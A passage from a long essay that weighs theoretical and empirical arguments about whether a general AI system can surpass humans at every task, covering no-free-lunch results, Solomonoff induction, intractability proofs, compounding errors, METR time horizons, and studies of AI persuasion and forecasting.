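Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for the kind of unevenness that matters by measuring structure with Kolmogorov complexity, the same shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter use for their weights. Hardly any possible dataset is compressible by this standard. At most about one in 500,000 strings of bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

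Real labels turned out to be much more compressible than random ones. A trained network can act as a compressor, because a label to which it assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. With ten equally common classes, storing a label directly takes 3.3 bits. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, storing that label takes 0.15 bits. Even after Goldblum and colleagues added the size of the compressed network and the decoding program, the total was well below direct storage for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard image collections. They also proved that for random labels, no network of limited size can do noticeably better than chance once the dataset is large enough.

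They then tested whether networks have a matching preference for simple patterns:

- They turned tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small vision networks on them. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other. An upper limit on the error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the measured error.
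- They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas. One such formula, (2 + *i*) × *i*, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its shortest formula grew longer. The larger versions gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the smaller ones did.
- They generated sequences with GPT-2, an older model, before any training, when its parameters were still random. Even then it produced simple repetitive sequences much more often than chance would.

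This is good evidence that one broad preference can be useful in many unrelated fields. But the datasets are not a random sample of the world's problems, since people presumably collected them because they expected to find patterns. And a general model that predicts airline delays much better than chance may still predict them less well than a model designed for airline delays. The results are strong evidence against the idea that the theorem makes general learners hopeless, but they don't settle whether specialised models do better.

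Goldblum and colleagues have an argument that bears more directly on specialists. Suppose a program trains 100 million different models and keeps whichever does best on 20,000 held-out examples. They calculate a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error rates on those examples and on new ones would differ by less than 3.4 percentage points. (Their formula actually gives 2.4.) Nobody could afford to run such a program, but it would count as one general learner even if every model inside it were a specialist.

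In a practical-scale experiment, they combined a small image network that does well on small datasets with a larger one that does well on large datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the larger one. The combination did well on both. This result could support either side, because the single learner consists of two networks with different strengths.

### Solomonoff's general learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner with extremely broad assumptions. It predicts a sequence of bits one at a time, a form into which people can translate most learning problems. It starts with every program that a chosen universal computer can run, and gives a program of *ℓ* bits the weight 2^(−*ℓ*). It discards the programs whose output does not begin with the bits observed so far, *x*. The prediction comes from the weight that is left:

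P(next bit is 1 | *x*) = *M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*), where *M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*)), summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

Suppose the data so far is 010101. If a program that repeats 01 forever takes 20 bits, and one that prints 010101 followed by endless 1s takes 35, the first has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight. If these were the only two candidates, the learner would be nearly certain that the next bit is 0. (Some programs never output another bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1.)

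According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if a program of *ℓ* bits generates the sequence, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most 2 ln 2 · *ℓ*, or about 1.4*ℓ*, however long the sequence continues. For a pattern with a 1,000-bit program, the expected number is therefore at most about 1,400. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest that this arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. That seems right, and so does Wolpert's reply that such work assumes a particular distribution, one that favours short programs, and so does not contradict his theorem.

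This guarantee does not carry over directly to a learner that gets no feedback after training. For that case, Lattimore and Hutter first proved that if simple problems are more likely in Solomonoff's sense, some algorithm has an expected error below 50%, a result they call "extremely weak". They then describe an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with the training labels, and show that it does well on structured problems if the training examples are good. Their illustration of bad examples uses the 16 four-bit strings as inputs, each labelled with its first bit. A learner trained only on the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably choose "always 0" as the simplest rule and mislabel the other eight. If the training examples were chosen by coin tosses, it would very likely find the right rule.

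Nobody can run Solomonoff's learner, because no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose some program eventually predicted every computable sequence correctly. We could then build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most 50%. This sequence is computable because the program is, yet the program never converges on the right answers, which contradicts the assumption.

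This applies to any predictor that a computer could run. It is a stronger obstacle to universal learning than the no-free-lunch theorem because it does not depend on averaging over problems. But producing the sequence that defeats a predictor requires running that predictor at every step. An opponent with a copy of the program could do this, but it is hard to see how a natural process such as the weather could.

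Approximation does not solve the problem. A program can get closer and closer to Solomonoff's probabilities, but nobody can tell how far away it still is. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who needs a prediction must stop the program at some point, and that a computable rule for stopping only produces another computable predictor, which will fail on some computable sequence. He also doubts that simplicity explains the learner's success. The proof that the learner eventually converges requires only that every candidate have some weight, so other weights would work as well in the long run. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the results also depend on the choice of universal computer, which can change the probability of a particular sequence by any factor.

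### Every learner needs a bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald drop the uniform average and keep the weaker statement that any algorithm learning from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In the example, "repeat" is wrong about 001 and "always 1" is right. Every such learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that makes it prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data. They add that many standard algorithms take a second input, a model that contains the assumptions, so people can use one algorithm in many fields by giving it different models.

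The theorems do not limit how broad a useful bias can be, and there is some reason to think that a broad bias can be nearly as accurate as a narrow one. Sterkenburg proves that if a mixture of predictors gives one of its members the weight *w*, the mixture's total logarithmic loss never exceeds that member's by more than −log *w*. The total loss of a mixture of 1,000 equally weighted specialists would therefore exceed that of the best specialist by at most about 10 bits, over a sequence of any length. However, the mixture would have to run all 1,000 specialists, and the guarantee is of little use if none of them suits the problem.

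A single trained network avoids that problem but has other limits. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out some short, simple algorithms. Writing out intermediate reasoning relaxes this limit but does not remove it. It is still unknown how much accuracy a broad learner gives up for a given amount of computation, and only experiments with actual systems can settle this.

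## Arguments that such a machine cannot be built

The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out a machine that beats people at everything people do. Researchers have offered several other arguments that such a machine is impossible, and one group claims a formal proof. Most of these arguments are meant to show that no machine can even match people, which would also rule out a machine that surpasses them at everything.

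### The intractability theorem

The boldest argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a kind of computation, so a program with human-like abilities could exist in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

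They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, and both are strings of bits. She wants a program *A*, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that responds to new situations roughly as a person might:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

- *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by guessing.
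- *n* is the length of the situations in bits.
- *ε*(*n*) is the required margin over guessing. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

This requirement is very lenient. If situations are 100 bits long, one of the two possible behaviours is human-like, and the margin is 1/*n*², the program has to be right only 50.01% of the time. Ingenia also has error-free data, a guarantee that a suitable program exists, and the freedom to use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She does not have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning.

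A task is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. But 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second.

The proof links AI-by-Learning to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples from an unknown source that labels strings of bits with a 0 or a 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the solver has to work out which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times to guard against bad luck. She would then judge the source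 predictable only if the best program clearly beat chance. This would solve the puzzle quickly, contradicting Hirahara's result.

The whole argument then looks like this:

1. Building a human-like machine from data means solving AI-by-Learning.
2. Anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
3. Nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
4. So nobody can build a human-like machine from data in a realistic time.

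Premise 3 depends on the conjecture that Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to a huge family of other problems, including many that people have tried for decades to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system people build in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests and fails in rigorous ones. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that van Rooij called human-level AGI "impossible". The argument would apply equally to combining specialised systems. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even if engineers could build models of separate mental abilities, they could not put them together in a reasonable time, because that would be a fast way of building the whole, which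 they argue does not exist.

### Two meanings of one letter

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem lies in premises 1 and 2. The theorem concerns a source of examples called *D*. When van Rooij and her colleagues describe Ingenia's task, *D* is the pattern of human behaviour, but in the proof *D* can be any source that a computer can sample quickly.

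If *D* is any source, premise 2 holds but premise 1 fails, because a machine could learn human behaviour without being able to learn everything else. If *D* is human behaviour, premise 1 is reasonable but nobody has shown premise 2. Ingenia's method might work very well on human behaviour but fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have no special connection with people.

Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that nobody can train a program to classify those photographs, although a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones.

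He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability problems, where the task is to make every condition in a list true at once. These problems are NP-hard in general, but they are easy when each condition involves only two variables, so showing that a particular problem is hard requires examining that problem. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. The known examples of unlearnable sources include cryptographic functions, whose designers tried to remove any pattern a learner could use.

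Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including cryptographic ones, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy anticipates this reply and argues that learning may become much easier if the data include the written working. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key and keeps the key out of the data, no learner can predict the result, but this failure is not interesting because no human could predict it either.

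They also present their theorem as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Ingenia has better data than any actual engineer. Guerzhoy points out that this does not follow, since they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder by letting *D* be anything. He does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AI. Van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have answered it in print. Van Rooij and Guest relied on the theorem again in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, another critical article on AI in psychology, from 2026 (listed in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*).

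Even a repaired theorem would leave two gaps. It would describe how difficulty grows as situations get longer without limit, but not the length at which the task becomes infeasible, so the "few decades" would still be a separate judgement. It would also apply to imitating humans, which a system need not do to outperform them. A chess program can beat Magnus Carlsen without playing the moves he would play, and in many positions it should play different ones.

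### Planning in the worst case

Goldfeder and colleagues use complexity theory more cautiously. Their argument, with its steps spelled out, is roughly:

1. Much of what people mean by being able to "do anything" is planning and making decisions under uncertainty.
2. Planning is intractable in the worst case.
3. A general system has to face the worst cases, while a specialist can avoid them by restricting the situations, goals and actions it deals with.
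4. So a general system pays a computational price that a specialist does not.

The support cited for premise 2 includes a 1994 result by Tom Bylander about STRIPS, a simple planning language. A STRIPS problem describes the world by a list of facts, each true or false. Every action has conditions that must hold beforehand and facts that it changes, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. With 30 facts there are about a billion possible states, and with 60 about a billion billion. Bylander proved that in general the problem is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems above. Work by Littman and others in 1998 found similar barriers when actions have uncertain results.

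"In general" covers every problem that anyone could write in the language, including ones designed to be as hard as possible. Many useful problems are much easier. For example, a robot that has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a large table can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but few people would need the shortest plan.

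Typical problems can also be hard. Modern cryptography, for example, depends on problems that seem to be hard in nearly every case. Worst-case results do not show whether typical cases are easy or hard, so researchers have to study the problems that matter, as with the satisfiability example.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, writing that worst-case hardness "does not mean planning is impossible in practice", only that nobody should expect broad generality to take little computation. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which is doubtful. A general planner can check whether a problem has an easy structure and use a quick method when it does. Narrow problems can also be hard. Chess generalised to boards of any size provably takes exponential time, even for a specialised program that plays nothing else.

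Humans face the same limits. Cognitive scientists often assume that human abilities must be tractable, since a brain has limited parts and limited time. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* argues that a process cannot explain how people think if it needs millions of years and more particles than the universe contains. So people do not solve the worst cases of planning either. They find workable plans for the cases they meet, and a machine could beat them by finding better plans for those cases.

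The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that human-level thinking requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone without checking everything one knows. The general problem is intractable, but Guerzhoy observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that nobody claims people always solve it exactly.

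A system assembled from specialised parts faces the same worst cases as a general planner if it accepts all the same problems. It can do better only by using structure in those problems, which a single system could also learn to use. One may use that structure more efficiently than the other, but Bylander's theorem has no bearing on which one does.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms and rules can prove every truth of arithmetic, provided that a computer could check its proofs and that it contains a modest amount of arithmetic. For any such system *F*, he constructed a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* contains no proof of *G*". If *F* contained a proof of *G*, it would also contain a proof that this proof exists, which contradicts *G*. A consistent *F* therefore contains no proof of *G*, so *G* is true.

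The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later books:

1. If a machine could match a human mathematician, the theorems it produced would be those of some consistent system *F*.
2. *F* cannot prove its own statement *G*.
3. A human mathematician can see that *G* is true.
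4. So no machine can match a human mathematician.

Premise 3 is too strong. To see that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. Without that knowledge she can conclude only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove this as well. Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared, and it has persisted. Consistency is hard to judge even for short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege believed that his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they led to a contradiction. A system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician does would probably be no easier to judge.

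Premise 1 also has a problem, because mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, as do language models. The theorem applies to consistent systems and does not limit what a fallible reasoner can get right.

If the argument succeeded, people would keep an advantage in one unusual ability, recognising certain statements about arithmetic. That would make the impossibility claim true, but machines could still be better at medicine, engineering and most mathematics. Penrose draws a broader conclusion. As Guerzhoy explains, he suggests that human thinking may be computation in some sense, but of a kind that no Turing machine can perform. Penrose looks for the source of this ability in quantum processes in the brain, a hypothesis about physics that Gödel's theorem does not support by itself.

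### The complexity of living systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from biology in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their case comes down to this:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can describe such a system mathematically in a way that would let a computer reproduce its behaviour.
3. A machine with human-level general intelligence would need such a description.
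4. So nobody can build one.

Premise 2 has some merit. A brain keeps changing, has no sharp boundary with its surroundings, and may respond differently to the same event on different days, so data about its past do not reliably predict its future. Forecasters have similar trouble predicting the weather a month ahead.

But premise 3 does not follow from any of this. A machine can do a translator's job by translating well, without predicting which word a particular translator would have chosen. Similarly, a weather simulation can produce realistic storms long after it has stopped predicting the actual ones. Engineers train language models without writing down equations for a brain.

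Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. That prediction now looks wrong because machines can write fluent text, although Landgrebe and Smith could reply that this is not the same as mastering a language. They are much more optimistic about narrow systems, so their view may support the case for specialised systems.

### The brain as an existence proof

A common reply to all such arguments is to cite the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. If the brain follows physical laws, then human-level intelligence is physically possible, and any proof to the contrary contains a mistake.

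Guerzhoy extends this reply to the process that produced brains. He concludes that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, meaning it would take exponentially many steps, then the fact that evolution produced them leaves two options. Either the widely believed conjecture behind such hardness results is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second option is less strange than it sounds, because creatures that can wonder about their origins will only find themselves in places where it happened. But he thinks that if people must choose, it is more reasonable to doubt the conjecture.

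They do not have to choose, because his own example of satisfiability suggests that the general problem may be hard even though the particular case that evolution faced was not. This explanation is compatible with the conjecture and does not require a miracle. It is also the most natural reading for anyone who already accepts his objection to van Rooij's theorem.

The existence of brains is weaker evidence than people sometimes suppose, and how much it proves depends on the opponent:

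- Penrose agrees that brains are physical. He denies that a digital computer can do what they do. Against him, the reply shows only that some kind of artefact could.
- Van Rooij and her colleagues agree that a suitable algorithm exists. They deny that engineers can find it by learning from data. Evolution did find one, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and it did not learn from recordings of human behaviour.
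- A child learns a language from a few years of experience, which shows that learning of this kind can be fast. But the child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and nobody knows how much of the work was done by then.

The reply also shows only that something can be as capable as a brain, not that anything can be more capable. That further step needs an argument from engineering, though a fairly short one. The brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on whatever food its owner could find and be built from slow cells, and engineers face none of these constraints. A machine that matched the best humans at everything and ran ten times faster would be superhuman at any task with a tight enough deadline. It would be surprising if human ability were the general limit of what is possible, except at tasks that leave no room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses.

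### Errors that multiply

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is arithmetical. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat it, citing a lecture he gave at Harvard in 2024, and write that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with prediction length". A language model produces its answer one token at a time. LeCun's slide gave the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as

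P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

where *e* is the probability of an error at each step. The formula depends on these assumptions:

1. Every step has the same probability *e* of going wrong.
2. Whether one step goes wrong does not depend on what happened at the others.
3. A single wrong step ruins the answer, and nothing later can repair it.

With *e* = 0.01, an answer of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of being correct. At 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If the assumptions were true, no model with a noticeable error rate could reliably complete long tasks.

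Assumption 3 does the most damage when it fails. A writer who mistypes one character in a hundred has almost no chance of typing a page without a slip, but writers finish books because they can go back and correct what they typed. Language models can do the same if they reread their work, run a program to see whether it crashes, or have a second model check the result. Suppose that they catch and repair 99% of their errors. The effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001:

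| Steps | No repair | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 37% |

With repair, the same problem returns in tasks a hundred times longer. Reliable checks along the way help more. A 1,000-step task could be divided into ten stages, with a test after each stage that always detects a mistake. If each stage succeeds 37% of the time, the model needs an average of 2.7 attempts per stage, or about 2,700 steps altogether. If it could test only the finished product, it would need an average of about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million steps. With tests at regular intervals, the expected work grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than exponentially.

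Such tests are common in programming and formal mathematics but much rarer in work such as planning a company's strategy, where a mistake may take years to show. A model may also fail to notice its own errors for the same reason it made them, so a repair rate of 99% should be measured rather than assumed.

Assumptions 1 and 2 are also doubtful, so the formula can greatly underestimate the success rate. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its tasks and has a 2% error rate per step on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, as before. At 1,000 steps it still succeeds on about half of its tasks, because all its errors fall in the other half.

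Errors would compound in the same way for people and for assembled systems if they worked without correction. Ten specialists in a row, each 95% reliable, would finish a job correctly only 60% of the time. Compounding errors therefore make long tasks difficult in general, and are no particular reason to prefer specialists to one general learner.

### How long the tasks have become

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has taken measurements that bear directly on LeCun's argument. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

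In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR (March 2026) then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% in a correction described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

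These figures show that the error rate can fall, but they do not refute the formula, since a model can have a long horizon and still make errors that accumulate. If failures came at a steady rate during a task, a horizon of 3.5 minutes would mean about an 18% chance of failure for each minute of human work, and a horizon of 16 hours would mean about 0.07%. The rate would have fallen by a factor of about 250 in roughly three years. Under the formula, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage. A given model's chance of success can therefore decay exponentially as tasks get longer, even while the length of task that newer models can manage grows rapidly.

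The same arithmetic supports part of LeCun's worry. Completing a task half the time is not good enough for most jobs. If the failure rate is steady, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failure rates are probably not steady, so these figures are rough, but a model can clearly have a long horizon and still be unreliable.

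In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are that long. Most of the tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, which makes errors easier to find and repair. The measured time horizons are therefore good evidence against a fixed barrier at a few hundred or a few thousand steps, but much weaker evidence about projects that last for months and have no test to check the work.

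## How far human ability lies below what is possible

How far a machine can surpass people depends on the task. Machines play chess far better than people, but they cannot play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, who already plays it perfectly. The evidence needed to show that a machine has surpassed people depends on how many tasks the claim covers.

### One task, many tasks, all tasks

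To show that a machine is superhuman at one task, someone has to test it against the best people and state the conditions, because the winner can depend on how much time each side had, which tools it could use, and whether the people worked alone or in a team.

A claim about many tasks also needs a list of tasks and a rule for counting them, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Benchmark scores are correlated, so a system that wins on one task is more likely to win on similar ones, but this doesn't guarantee a win on any particular task.

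The claim that a machine outperforms people at every task is almost impossible to confirm, though a single counterexample would refute it. If a machine were tested on 300 tasks drawn at random from everything people do, and it really loses at 1% of tasks, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of winning all 300. So by the usual 95% standard, even a perfect score would not rule out people being better at nearly 1% of tasks. Read strictly, the claim is already false, because a good player of noughts and crosses can always force a draw. It makes more sense to require only that the machine never does worse than the best people and does better wherever improvement is possible.

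Most people who predict superintelligence claim less than this. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says they expect systems far more capable than the most capable humans at "virtually every cognitive task". The word "virtually" allows exceptions, so such a system could exist even if the impossibility claim were true. Williams also cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, which a mathematician at Anthropic found while working with Claude. The result is impressive, but it is evidence of what a person and a machine can do together.

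### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways of exceeding people in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

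Quality is the hardest of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence to define. Chimpanzees would not discover calculus no matter how many of them worked on it or for how long, and Bostrom has in mind a similar gap between humans and a system of this kind. He also thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so the distinction matters mainly for what a system can do directly.

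An assembled system is the natural route to collective superintelligence, provided that its parts cover enough fields. It could also reach speed superintelligence, because many parts can work at the same time, but only for work that divides well. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, adding parallel workers can't make the whole job more than ten times faster, and any further gain requires faster individual parts.

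It is less clear whether an assembled system could reach quality superintelligence. It would do so in one field if one of its parts did. To do so across fields, it would need to find ideas that depend on knowledge held in several parts at once, and it is uncertain whether the parts could do this by exchanging messages. Bostrom allowed that a collective could become so closely integrated that it amounted to a single mind.

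### Why some tasks may have a low ceiling

Some researchers accept that machines can surpass people but expect the margin to be small at many important tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think that the main limitation of human thinking is speed, and that most real-world tasks do not require superhuman speed. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random, and they think people are already close to that limit.

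Forecasting shows how this works. Suppose an event has probability *p*, given everything anyone could find out, and a forecaster gives it the probability *q*. One common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between *q* and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

If an event has probability *p*, a forecaster who gives it probability *f* can expect a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², where lower is better. Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If *p* is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.6 can expect a score of 0.22 and a perfect one can expect 0.21, so even unlimited intelligence would improve the score by only 0.01.

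The weak point is the phrase "everything anyone could find out". Suppose that half of these events really have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and that a better researcher can tell which are which. The lowest possible score then falls from 0.21 to 0.17, so some of the apparent randomness may be ignorance.

Chaos and lack of data also limit forecasts. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend a useful forecast by only about a week. Election forecasters lack data, and may have only 15 comparable cases. If the governing party won about half of them, the estimate of how often it wins has a standard error of 13 percentage points. A machine would have the same 15 cases, though it might learn something relevant from other kinds of event.

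Narayanan and Kapoor name two test cases, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at either task, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They admit that the predictions are not fully precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or limited patience.

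If they are right, the result would usually be a near tie. A low ceiling is therefore no reason to think people will stay ahead, and it gives little support to the impossibility claim. A small margin can also have large consequences. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets has about an 89% chance of being ahead after a thousand bets.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI model that argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

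| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
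| 19 professional canvassers | The topics, a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within that experiment. Measured the same way, its lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. The AI persuaders were general learners such as Claude and Gemini, which Hackenburg and colleagues simply instructed to persuade by providing information.

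They also tested why the AI did better. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When they limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

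In Bostrom's terms, this advantage looks like speed rather than quality. It also counts against the assumption that speed rarely matters, because a chat about government policy does not seem to require fast reactions. However, the rules may have exaggerated the difference, since the persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A debater with a file of ready-made arguments might have done better.

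In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the effects had faded. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

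None of this meets Narayanan and Kapoor's condition about self-interest. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and they often give to charity voluntarily, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier study in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. The human persuaders also worked alone and without tools. A proper test would require persuading people to do something that clearly harms them, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve that for more than trivial stakes.

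Their exact prediction therefore remains untested. But their broader view, that trained people are already near the limit at persuasion, is now hard to defend for text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, established relationships or professions such as sales and politics, where people may do better.

### Forecasting

Most AI forecasters that compete with the best people are systems assembled from several parts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the usual design as a leading language model in a harness that guides it through a long research process. Some developers also set up debates about the answer between models from several companies.

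The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the comparison closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions, because it compares a team of its best forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the best AI systems ("bots"). The bots' score is roughly 100 times the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer.

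That difference is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), but Wilson's figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be ahead by about 6. Pros still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten.

The AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. It was written shortly before that result by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, and it attributes the AI systems' main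 advantage to speed and capacity, since they can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week.

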